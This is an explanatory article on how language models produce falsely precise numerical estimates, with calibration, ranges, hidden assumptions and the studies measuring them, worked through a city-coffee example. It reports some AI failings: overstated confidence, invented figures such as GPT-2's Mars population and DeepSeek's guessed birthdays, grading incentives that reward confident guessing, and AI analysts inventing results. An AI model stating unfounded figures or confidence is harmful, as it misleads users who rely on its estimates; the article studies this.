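# Calibrated uncertainty and explicit assumptions in language models' numerical estimates

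## What a numerical estimate tells the reader

A numerical estimate is an approximate value for a quantity nobody has measured exactly, such as the size of a market, the share of adults with a medical condition, or next year's sales. When people ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for such estimates, they often get a single figure. A reader can judge that figure better if it comes with a range, and better still if the answer also includes the assumptions behind it. Research on getting language models to give ranges that reflect the real uncertainty and to state their assumptions is young, but it borrows most of its ideas from statistics, weather forecasting and the science of measurement.

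Suppose a user asks how many cups of coffee the cafés of a city of one million people sell in a year, and a model answers "51.9 million". This is a point estimate, a single number with no stated range. In the physical sciences, a written value has an implied margin of half its last unit, so a ruler marked in millimetres gives lengths to within half a millimetre. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, argue that people read each other's estimates in much the same way. Read like this, "51.9 million" means between 51.85 and 51.95 million, a margin of 50,000 cups either way. That is roughly a third of a day's sales, since the city would sell about 142,000 cups a day. Nobody could know the total so closely without the cafés' sales records. The answer is therefore an example of false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the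 evidence behind it supports.

When a person gives an exact figure, its precision is some evidence that they are confident and accurate. Welsh and colleagues had 40 participants read a list of facts and then answer questions from memory. Participants tended to round more when they felt less sure, and their more exact answers tended to be more accurate, though the link was weak. Seven participants never rounded, and their average error was 23.3%, against 12.6% for everyone else. They seem to have typed final digits that meant nothing. Listeners still tend to trust exact figures. Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes an experiment in which volunteers clearly preferred advisers who gave more precise figures, but a language model's precise figures may not deserve the same trust.

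The answer also gives no range and omits its assumptions, meaning any definition, scope, date, method or input value that the estimate depends on and that could reasonably have been different. The reader can't tell whether a bakery with an espresso machine or a hotel bar counts as a café, which year the total refers to, or what values went into the calculation, if there was one. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, holds that a measurement result is "complete only when accompanied by a statement of the uncertainty". It also explains that how fully a quantity must be defined depends on the precision required. Giving the length of a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre requires specifying the temperature and pressure, because the bar expands and contracts, but giving it to the nearest millimetre does not. Similarly, whether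 bakeries count as cafés may hardly matter if the answer is "somewhere between 25 and 100 million", but it matters a great deal if the answer is given to three digits.

### Ranges, and how often they contain the truth

A stated range gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a probability, as in "90% likely to be between 25 and 100 million cups". Calibration is the agreement between the stated probability and how often such ranges contain the true value. It is hard to judge from one range, since even a calibrated model's 90% ranges should miss one time in ten. The test needs many questions with known answers. Suppose a model gives 90% ranges for 200 questions and 124 of them contain the true value. Its coverage is 124 out of 200, or 62%. A calibrated model would have had about 180 such ranges, give or take four or so by chance, so this model's ranges are too narrow. If 199 had contained the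 true value, the ranges would have been too wide, which is also poor calibration. Small tests are weak evidence of calibration, because even a calibrated model would have seven or fewer correct ranges out of ten about 7% of the time.

Ranges can have the right coverage and still be too wide to be useful. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation that draws a new average for the outcome each day. An ideal forecaster sees that average and centres the forecast on it, while a "climatological" forecaster ignores it and issues the same broad forecast every day. Both forecasters' 90% ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time, but the climatological ranges are about 41% wider. Similarly, someone who gave the same huge range for every city's coffee sales could be calibrated but would tell a café owner nothing specific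 to their city.

The missing property is sharpness, meaning how narrow the ranges are. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and the order of those two demands matters. Sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, so anyone can measure it before a single true answer is in, and a model with narrow ranges is sharp whether or not it is right. (Proper scoring rules combine the two properties in one score.)

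### Times or divided by

People usually write a range as "plus or minus", but this gives impossible values when the uncertainty is large and the quantity cannot be negative. For example, if an estimate of the number of cups of coffee cafés sell is "50 million, plus or minus 60 million", the range includes sales as low as minus 10 million cups.

Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, found summaries throughout the scientific literature that imply impossible negative values. One study reported insulin concentrations in rat blood as 296 plus or minus 172. The usual way to get a range that holds 95% of the animals is to double the margin, which here gives −48 to 640. Limpert and Stahel propose a "times-divide" notation instead: 256, times or divided by 1.71. Applying the factor twice gives 87 to 753, all of which are possible concentrations. They write about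 variation among measurements, but the same arithmetic works for uncertainty about a single unknown total. For example, "50 million cups, times or divided by 2" means a range of 25 to 100 million.

A range of 25 to 100 million cups around an estimate of 50 million extends further above the estimate than below it, but it is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, and it turns multiplication into addition. The logarithms of 25, 50 and 100 million are about 7.4, 7.7 and 8.0, so halving and doubling are steps of equal size. A logarithmic scale also suits rough estimates because most of them are products. If an estimator multiplies residents by cups per resident and the second figure is twice what it should be, the total will be too, whatever the size of the city.

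An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or one whole step on a base-10 logarithmic scale. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) define a number's order of magnitude as its base-10 logarithm rounded down, which gives 7 for 51.9 million. This definition can mislead as a test of accuracy, because 9.9 million and 10.1 million have different orders of magnitude even though they are close. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) instead measure the distance between the logarithms of the answer and the true value. They count an answer as correct to the order of magnitude if it is within half a step of the truth, a factor of about 3.2, and as catastrophically wrong if it is off by more than a factor of 100.

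### Fermi problems as a test for AI

The café question is a Fermi problem, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was famous for getting good answers from very little data. A Fermi estimate multiplies a few guessed quantities, and people usually judge it by its order of magnitude. For example, one café cup per resident per week in a city of one million gives 52 million cups a year. An estimate can also start by ruling out impossible values. *Fermi Calculation Examples* does this for the number of piano tuners in Chicago, which must be smaller than the population of the world, smaller than that of the United States, and, since piano tuners are rare, far smaller than the city's 2.6 million.

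*How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) turned such problems into a test for AI. (EMNLP is a research conference on language processing.) Its realFP set holds 928 questions from websites, quizzes and student olympiads, 558 of them reserved for testing. Each comes with a reference answer, a list of supporting facts and a small program that computes the answer from the facts. One question asks how many litres of water a school uses in a week. The program multiplies 7 days by 18 litres per student by 516 students to get 65,016 litres. That figure is falsely precise, but an answer can score well without matching it exactly. An exact match earns 1 point, and an answer loses a third of a point for each order of magnitude it is off.

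The language models of 2021 did badly. Kalyan and colleagues trained T5, a Google model, on example problems. When it answered the real questions directly, with no facts supplied, it scored between 0.11 and 0.13, which is lower than the 0.22 scored by answering "1000" to every question.

Later models have done better on the test but still get many questions wrong. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from 0.40 to 0.50 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now old models. Fortuna and Bertalanič put 529 of the test questions to 15 modest-sized, freely downloadable models. Depending on the model, single answers were correct to the order of magnitude on 12–34% of questions and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30–63%. Neither result is much evidence of how well the strongest current systems would do. Fortuna and Bertalanič also audited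 the answer key and flagged possible errors in the answers to 5.5% of the questions.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A wide range around the café figure could have three causes. The question may be ambiguous because the user never said what counts as a café. The model can then state a definition or ask the user for one. The model may also lack knowledge, for example if last year's sales are recorded in accounts it has not seen. In that case it needs more data. Or the quantity may not be settled yet, as with next year's sales, which depend on future openings, prices and weather. Data on past sales will narrow the range, but some uncertainty will remain until the year is over.

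Researchers more often divide uncertainty into "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and "aleatoric" uncertainty, which cannot be reduced. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the aleatoric kind with a fair coin, for which no extra information would improve on 50%. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) groups vague questions with inherent randomness, even though the user can clear up a vague question with one sentence. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) raise this objection in *Position*. They argue that once a chatbot can ask questions, the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty becomes a matter of choice, and that questions with missing information need their own category. Their example is "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries.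 They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known collection of Google queries contain ambiguities of this sort. A model that doesn't ask may fill the gap with its own guess, they write. The answer then rests on assumptions the user cannot see, as "51.9 million" does.

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), researchers rewrote unclear questions to make them clear and asked the same models again. Uncertainty in the answers fell most for questions already labelled as ambiguous and least for those labelled as gaps in knowledge. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to analyse it, but rarely show this when simply asked to answer. Asking a model to name the cause of its own uncertainty is also unreliable, because according to *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve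 the Uncertainty* (2025), models tend to attribute it to the question and seldom to their own lack of ability.

### What a model states, how its answers vary, what it encodes

A language model writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. People or automated checks then score its answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

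There are at least three places to look for a model's uncertainty about coffee. The first is the text, where the model may state a range or a level of confidence. The second is the sampling spread, which is how much its answers vary when someone asks the same question repeatedly. The third is the internal state, the large array of numbers the network computes before it writes the next token.

Piskorz and colleagues compared a model's internal state with the spread of its sampled answers. They gave Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, sequences of numbers to continue, sampled its continuations repeatedly, and trained simple "probes" to predict those samples from the internal state alone. The probes got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time and also tracked how widely the samples scattered, so the internal state encoded the spread of possible answers before the model had written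 a digit. However, continuing a number sequence is very different from estimating café sales, and the probes recover how much the model's answers differ from each other, not how far they are from the truth.

A model's stated confidence can differ from both its accuracy and the confidence implied by its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that small models stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities on the same questions. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers an explanation. A model generates statements of confidence as it does any other text, and it has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. This is plausible for a model trained only to predict text, but it leaves open how much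 later training can correct the mismatch.

A model's repeated answers, stated range and internal state can all agree even when its estimate is wrong. It might answer between 50 and 54 million on all twenty attempts, state an equally narrow range, and have an internal state consistent with that range, while the city's cafés actually sell 15 million cups. In all 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested, repeated answers to a question were mostly wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

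## How a model comes to write one exact-looking figure

A model that puts a city's café sales at "51.9 million" cups usually has no such number stored. It generates the figure one token at a time, and the figure looks exact mostly because of how models write numbers, rather than how much information they have about cafés.

### One draw, digit by digit

Some models, including Llama-2, write every digit as a separate token, which makes the process easy to follow. Others put several digits in one token, but the principle is the same. Suppose a model that writes one digit at a time has written "The cafés sell about", and every answer it might give lies between 10 and 70 million. It gives the first digit a 30% chance of being 1, 15% of being 3, 25% of being 4, 25% of being 5, and 5% of being 6. The software happens to draw a 5. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token, given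 that the text now ends in 5, and the software draws again.

| Text so far | Token drawn | Probability of that token | Probability of the figure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| "about" | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| "about 5" | 1 | 25% | 6.25% |
| "about 51" | decimal point | 40% | 2.5% |
| "about 51." | 9 | 20% | 0.5% |

The probability of the whole figure is the product of the steps. If the bar means "given the text so far", then

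p(51.9) = p(5) × p(1 | 5) × p(. | 51) × p(9 | 51.) = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.005.

The model would write "51.9 million" about once in 200 attempts, and 30% of its attempts would give a figure below 20 million. Even after writing "51.", it had only a one-in-five chance of writing 9 next. The reader sees only one attempt, in which the 9 looks as certain as the 5, and can't infer these probabilities from it.

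Developers can switch off the randomness by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The model then gives the same figure every time. The probabilities are unchanged, so this consistency is not a sign of certainty. The figure may also be a poor summary of those probabilities. In the coffee example, greedy decoding picks 1 as the first digit, which limits the answer to less than 20 million cups, although 70% of the probability lies at 30 million or more. Piskorz and colleagues found that when Llama-2-7B continued series of numbers between −1 and 1, greedy answers were somewhat less accurate than the median of 100 random draws. The average squared error against the true next number was 0.067 for greedy answers and 0.055 for the median.

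Asking a model the same question several times can reveal variation that a single precise answer hides. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn.

The preceding words can also lead a model to write a figure when none exists. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) gives an extreme case from GPT-2 XL, an old model that had learned only to predict text. Given the opening "The population of Mars is approximately", it continued with 6.6 billion people and a population density of 4.16 per square kilometre. Sentences that open this way almost always continue with a number, so a model that predicts text supplies one.

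Newer models often write out a calculation first, which is another way they produce exact-looking digits. Suppose a model guesses that 35% of a million residents buy 2.85 café coffees a week. Over 52 weeks that makes 51.87 million cups, or 51.9 million after rounding. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer would have been 54.6 million if the model had sampled "3" instead of "2.85".

### Favourite numbers

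People tend to round when they feel unsure, but models' rounding seems to depend more on the kind of task. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined the percentages that models recommend putting into different investments. Depending on the model, between 89% and 100% of these figures were multiples of 5, whereas an even spread over whole numbers would give 20%. When models in the GPT-5.4 family searched the web first, the share of multiples of 5 fell from 89–97% to 63–69%. *CBEval* (2024) reported a similar skew toward multiples of 5 when a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100.

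Chat models avoid round numbers when asked for a random one. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared 15 base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. The study calculated the probability of every possible answer directly, without sampling. The base models gave multiples of 10 about as much probability as they would have if every number were equally likely. The tuned models avoided them almost completely, perhaps because a round number doesn't look random.

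Tuning also concentrated the probability on fewer numbers in all 15 pairs. In one set-up, the tuned version of Google's small Gemma 3 4B put practically all its probability on 17 when asked for a number from 1 to 30. Nothing in the question favoured 17, yet repeating it would have shown almost no spread in the answers. Close agreement between a model's answers can therefore come from tuning rather than knowledge.

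There is some evidence that models also favour particular digits. In real-world data, 1 is the most common leading digit and 9 the least common, a pattern known as Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (2025) tested models on problems whose correct answers used all digits equally often, and found that the models still favoured small digits.

These tasks all differ somewhat from estimating coffee sales. People also prefer round numbers for grades and portfolio shares, so the models may be following convention. Still, the results give little reason to treat the choice between "50 million" and "51.9 million" as a sign of how much relevant information the model has.

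### How models represent size

Studies of language models' internal states suggest that models represent a number's size as well as its digits, and that the scale for size is closer to logarithmic than linear.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave six models short prompts that led them to repeat a number, and recorded the internal state just before the number appeared. They used numbers close to successive powers of ten and projected the states onto the line along which they varied most. The gap between successive powers of ten grows tenfold at each step on a linear scale but stays the same on a logarithmic scale, which is a growth factor of 1. The six models had factors between 0.54 and 1.33. The numbers were in nearly the right order along the line for five models, but only loosely so for Llama 3.1 8B. The result depends partly on the method,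 because a projection fitted to the numbers' actual values gave factors from about 1 to 15.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distance between models' internal states for every pair of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Logarithmic spacing fitted these distances better than even spacing in every layer of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B that the main test covered. In Llama's best-fitting layers, it accounted for 83–88% of the variation in distance, against 14–32% for even spacing. The number of digits explained much less of the variation than size did, so the pattern is not just an effect of longer numbers taking more tokens. Cacioli argues that earlier studies found an even scale because a logarithmic curve looks almost straight over a short range.

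A model that represents numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale might estimate the order of magnitude of coffee sales more reliably than the third digit. However, a pattern in the model's internal state need not control what it writes. Cacioli asked the models to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% to 89% as the ratio between the quantities grew, which is consistent with a logarithmic scale, but Mistral's depended more on the difference between them. Shifting Llama's internal state towards larger or smaller numbers changed its answers slightly when done in an early layer and hardly at all in a later one, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest.

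### Reading the spread before the first digit

Piskorz and colleagues trained their probes on number series built from waves, other simple curves and random noise, drawing 100 continuations of each series from Llama-2-7B. The probe for the spread is a small separate network that reads the internal state of the model's last eight layers at the end of a series and predicts where the 100 draws will fall.

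The numbers ranged from thousandths to thousands, and ordinary methods would have fitted mainly the largest ones. One part of the probe therefore predicts the order of magnitude, and another predicts the value within that order. To capture the spread, the probe gives seven cut-off points. Two of these are the values below which 5% and 95% of the draws should fall, which gives a 90% range.

To check the predicted spread, the researchers counted how many draws fell inside the predicted ranges, using four sets of series with numbers of different sizes:

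| Range predicted by the probe | Share of the model's draws inside it, across the four sets |
|---|---|
| 50% | 48.2–52.7% |
| 90% | 90.5–91.3% |
| 95% | 95.4–96.1% |

The probe performed worse on real data. The researchers assembled about 45,000 sequences from 31 collections, including records of births and airline passengers. When the probe was trained on other sequences from the same collections, its 90% ranges contained 88.5% of the model's draws. That share was 82.1% on collections left out of its training, and 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series.

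Llama-2's internal state thus holds information that a single figure leaves out, but these percentages are based on the model's own samples, not on true values. The researchers compared single predictions with the true next number, but did not do the same for the ranges. The task was also favourable, because a noisy series shows how much its values vary, whereas a question about coffee sales gives no such clue.

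### Honest probabilities from text prediction

Whether a model's spread reflects its likely error depends on how developers trained it. The first stage, predicting text, rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in the training text. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 25% of the texts that reach a certain point continue with a 5. A model that gives 5 a probability of 25% receives an average penalty of 0.56, if all other tokens count as one alternative. Raising the probability to 50% increases the penalty to 0.69, and lowering it to 10% increases it to 0.65.

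Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole answers. If a model gave too much probability to a large group of answers, scaling down that group's probability would reduce the model's penalty, so training should remove such errors. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They put each question to a model many times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and used the most common answer's share of the attempts as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. If the most common answer made up 70% of the attempts, it was right about 70% of the time.

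Tuning with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, broke the match between confidence and accuracy, and so did asking a model to reason step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this happens because a model can learn to match the two only if it can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer, which is difficult when the answer depends on a calculation it hasn't yet written. This matters for estimates because current chatbots are tuned and often calculate first. However, the tests scored each answer as either right or wrong, while an estimate can be off by 5% or by a factor of 50.

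OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a well-known example, a plot of the probability that the model gave to each option in multiple-choice questions against how often that option was correct. Before the later stages of training, the points lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, but afterwards they lay well away from it. Choosing between four options is much simpler than estimating a quantity, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes the damage as a general effect of later training, and blames developers for optimising accuracy without measuring calibration.

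### Why grading one number gives no credit for a range

Later training rewards answers that score well under some grading rule. In the coffee example, we can assume that the model's probabilities are its best guide to the truth and, to keep the arithmetic simple, replace each band with its midpoint. Sales are then 15 million cups with a probability of 30%, 35 million with 15%, 45 million with 25%, 55 million with 25%, or 65 million with 5%. The single answer that scores best depends on the grading rule.

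| What the grader scores | Best single answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the number is right | 15 million | It is the most probable value |
| The absolute error | 45 million | It is the median |
| The squared error | 38 million | It is the mean |

The three rules lead the same model, with the same information, to three very different figures. The 38 million isn't even one of the values it considers possible. Yet the rules share a blind spot, which is easiest to see for squared error. If x is the model's answer and Y is the true value, the expected penalty is

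E[(Y − x)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − x)².

Here E means the average over the model's probabilities and Var(Y) is the variance, a measure of how widely those probabilities spread. The model can bring the second term down to zero by answering 38 million. The variance, which corresponds to a typical error of about 17 million cups, stays the same whatever the model writes. If it adds "probably between 15 and 65 million", its score does not change. Absolute error and right-or-wrong grading ignore the addition too, because they also look at one number. The partial credit in the realFP set of Fermi problems has the same limitation. (Some scores do reward a good range, and developers can train on them.)

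Kalai and colleagues argue that when a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, "I don't know" can never score higher than a guess that has some chance of being right. A model asked for a date may earn the point by writing "September 30", but a vague answer such as "Sometime in autumn" earns nothing even if it is true. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose building penalties for wrong answers into the main tests and stating those penalties in the instructions.

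The argument is convincing for a model that must choose between a figure and an admission of ignorance, or between a figure and a range. It is weaker for a model that can give both a figure and a range. Adding a range to "45 million" doesn't change the score under the rules in the table, so these rules alone don't explain why a model would leave the range out. Other influences must determine whether it includes one, such as the style of the training text, instructions to be brief, and the preferences of the people who rate answers.

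Raters may well prefer confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that they often choose confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and that automated scorers trained on their choices learn the same preference. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and so hedge little. Both papers are reporting other researchers' conclusions, and neither compares ratings for the same estimate with and without a range. *GPT-4 Technical Report* warns that training on human ratings can also make a model hedge too much, even on harmless requests.

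### Models that volunteer a range

Current models sometimes give more than a single figure. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of numerical forecasting, reports that GPT-5.1, when asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, forecast about 4.76 million and added, without being asked, a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. The reply also specified that the figures were for the metropolitan area and included an offer to redo them for the city itself. This is far more useful than a bare "4.76 million", but the range came without a probability, so nobody can tell how often such ranges should contain the true value.

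Montreal is one example, and perhaps an easy one, since published population forecasts often include high and low scenarios that a model can imitate. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied more systematically whether models express doubt unprompted. They gave five freely downloadable models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. They attempted the other 471, but only 27 of those answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

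The hedges that did appear were a weak guide to accuracy. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) likewise found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated unless the prompt asked for them or the models had special training.

These results may not apply to estimates. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which probably discouraged caveats, and most people would expect a plain answer to a trivia question. A model might be more likely to give a range for next year's coffee sales than for the name of a tribe. Neither study counted numerical ranges, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.1's reply about Montreal is typical of current models.

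## The assumptions inside an estimate

When GPT-5.1 forecast Montreal's population, it specified that the figures covered the metropolitan area, which has more than twice as many people as the city. Without that detail, a reader who wanted the city's population would have mistaken the metropolitan figures for it, and the model's range would not have revealed the error.

Code that models write from short requests raises the same problem. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) defines an implicit assumption as a choice that the code depends on but the request doesn't state, when another choice would also have met the request but made the code behave differently. For example, when a prompt asked for two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote code that returned their positions in the list. Wu's collection of 180 ambiguous programming tasks contains 676 such assumptions, with at least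 two in each task.

The definition also applies to estimates. Counting hotel bars as cafés is an implicit assumption, and so is leaving them out. The population of one million is not, because the user supplied it.

### What an estimate can leave unsaid

Suppose a model answers the coffee question with a top-down calculation, which starts from a large total and scales it down by shares and rates:

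1,000,000 residents × 0.5 who buy coffee out × 2 cups a week × 52 weeks = 52 million cups a year

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others. The alternative values are invented, but all are plausible.

| Kind of assumption | What the calculation takes for granted | An alternative | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Coffee bought anywhere outside the home counts | Only coffee from cafés counts, which is 30% of it | 16 million cups |
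| Scope | The city ends at its official boundary | The city includes suburbs, with 2.5 million residents in all | 130 million cups |
| Date | The year is an ordinary one | Cafés closed for three months that year | 39 million cups |
| Unit | The answer is in cups | The answer is in litres, at a quarter of a litre a cup | 13 million litres |
| Method | The estimate starts from residents | It starts from one café's sales | Depends on new guesses |
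| Input values | Half of residents buy coffee out | 40% do | 42 million cups |
| Factors left out | Only residents buy coffee | Visitors buy one cup for every four that residents buy | 65 million cups |

The user asked about cafés, but the first row shows that the calculation also counts coffee from petrol stations and fast-food counters.

The categories overlap, since leaving out visitors could also count as scope. A more useful division separates ambiguities in the question (definition, scope, date and unit), which the user can settle, from gaps in knowledge about the city (input values and missing factors), which need evidence. A range suits gaps in knowledge much better than ambiguities. A model could give a range of 16 to 130 million to cover several meanings of the question, but the user has only one in mind.

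### Combining uncertain inputs

Once the meaning is fixed, the model still has to guess two inputs. Suppose it is 90% confident in each of two ranges. The share of residents who buy coffee out is between 0.33 and 0.75, which is within a factor of 1.5 of its guess, and the number of cups is between 1 and 4 a week, which is within a factor of 2.

Multiplying the two lowest values gives 17 million cups a year, and multiplying the two highest gives 156 million. That range is too wide for 90% confidence if the errors are independent, meaning that knowing the error in one guess doesn't help predict the error in the other. Both guesses would then seldom be far too high, or far too low, at once.

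The usual remedy is to add the squares of the logarithms. If f₁ and f₂ are the factors for the two inputs, the combined factor F satisfies

(log F)² = (log f₁)² + (log f₂)²

The rule works because logarithms turn a product into a sum, and the variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances. With base-10 logarithms, the coffee example gives

(log F)² = (log 1.5)² + (log 2)² = 0.176² + 0.301² = 0.031 + 0.091 = 0.122

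The square root of 0.122 is about 0.349, and 10 to the power 0.349 is about 2.23. Dividing and multiplying 52 million by this factor gives a 90% range of 23 to 116 million cups. The rule is exact if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a fair approximation for many other shapes. Under a bell curve, the wider range of 17 to 156 million would have a 98% chance of containing the true value.

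The simple rule assumes that the errors in the two inputs are independent. A model trained mostly on text about cities full of cafés might overestimate both inputs, which calls for a wider range. If the correlation between the two errors on the logarithmic scale is ρ, the sum of squared logarithms needs an extra term, 2ρ × log f₁ × log f₂. A correlation of 0.5 raises the combined factor to 2.6 and widens the range to 20–136 million. The errors can also be negatively correlated, which calls for a narrower range than the simple rule gives. For example, if the model counts people who buy one coffee a month as buyers, the share of buyers goes up but the average number of cups per buyer goes down.

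The method can also produce impossible values for shares, since no more than 100% of residents can buy coffee. With an estimate of 50%, a factor of 1.5 is fine, but a factor of 3 would put the upper bound at 150%.

### Which input matters most

Sensitivity analysis means changing one part of a calculation to see how far the answer moves. The squared logarithms already show much of this. The number of cups, which is uncertain by a factor of 2, contributes 0.091 of the total of 0.122, or about 75%. The share of residents, which is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, contributes the other 25%. The gap is this large because squaring magnifies the difference between the two factors.

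The next table shows how the range would narrow if the model looked up one input and found that its guess was exactly right.

| Input the model looks up | Combined factor | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.23 | 23–116 million |
| Share of residents who buy coffee out | 2 | 26–104 million |
| Cups per buyer per week | 1.5 | 35–78 million |

A survey of how often people buy coffee would therefore narrow the range far more than a survey of how many people buy it. More exact population figures would hardly help, because the range would still be 23 to 116 million if the population were uncertain by a factor of 1.05.

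None of this accounts for a different definition or boundary. Counting only coffee from cafés gives 16 million cups and including the suburbs gives 130 million, both outside the range. The 90% applies only if the user meant coffee bought anywhere within the official boundary, and better data on coffee habits would not change that.

Making both changes, so that the estimate counts only cafés but includes the suburbs, gives 39 million. This is inside the original range, although it is the answer to a different question. A test with known answers could therefore mark the range as correct even if the model used the wrong definition and the wrong boundary.

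A model can correct the definition by adding another input, the share of bought coffee that comes from cafés. If it estimates this share at 0.3, with 90% confidence of being within a factor of 1.5, the overall estimate becomes 16 million cups, with a range of about 6 to 38 million. The combined factor grows from 2.2 to 2.5 because the new input is also uncertain. Correcting a definition can therefore make an estimate less certain in relative terms while bringing it closer to what the user asked for.

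### How often models name their assumptions

Researchers have studied hidden assumptions more closely in data analysis than in quick estimates. In a data analysis, the model works from a set of records and writes code, so researchers can see its choices in the code.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on prediction tasks in child welfare, healthcare and employment, and collected 9,240 responses. In the child-welfare task, hotline staff must decide whether to investigate a report about a child, so they need to know how likely another report is if nobody investigates. But past records include children whose families were investigated and perhaps helped. A program trained on all the records predicts the chance of another report under past practice, and it may rate a child as low-risk because help worked. It therefore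 estimates the wrong quantity, as does an estimate that counts all coffee bought outside the home when the user asked about cafés.

When the prompt didn't hint at this problem, the six models tested in August 2026 wrote code for the right quantity in 20% of employment responses and in no child-welfare or healthcare responses. Five newer models did so in 78% of employment responses, 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. With three other prompts that explained in plain language how past decisions affected the outcomes, the newer models got the quantity right in 1,345 of 1,350 responses. The newer models could evidently solve the problem, but often didn't unless the prompt raised it.

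Another prompt told the models to train only on people who had not received the intervention. This procedure is sound only under certain assumptions, mainly that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to intervene was unrelated to how they would have fared without it. That assumption fails if hotline staff acted on worrying details missing from the records. Among responses that implemented the procedure properly, 13 of 534 from the older models (2.4%) and 95 of 450 from the newer ones (21.1%) named at least one of its assumptions.

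The newer models differed widely. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of 30 responses, while the other four newer models together did so in 25 of 120. The low overall rates may also be partly due to the prompt, which prescribed the method, so a model could reasonably have left the user to justify it. The results therefore don't show how often a model would state its assumptions about coffee, where it has to choose the method itself.

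The newer models were more open about the wrong target. In 86 of the 150 child-welfare responses without a hint, they explained the problem but did not fix it in the code. An AI judge found that 63 of those 86 explicitly warned that the code did not predict outcomes without intervention. Like the estimate "52 million cups, including petrol stations", such a response does not give users what they asked for, but it lets them see the difference.

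### Same data, different answers

Repeating an analysis can reveal choices that are not visible in a single answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected 4,946 analyses from four models in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen families. Each analysis tested one of three hypotheses, such as that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, or that people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, so the models could not disagree because they were measuring different things.

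A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, some of them for invented results. The 3,303 that passed still produced conflicting results. On television news, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. The runs differed in how many other viewer characteristics they adjusted for, which type of statistical model they used, how they calculated the margin of error, and how they combined survey years.

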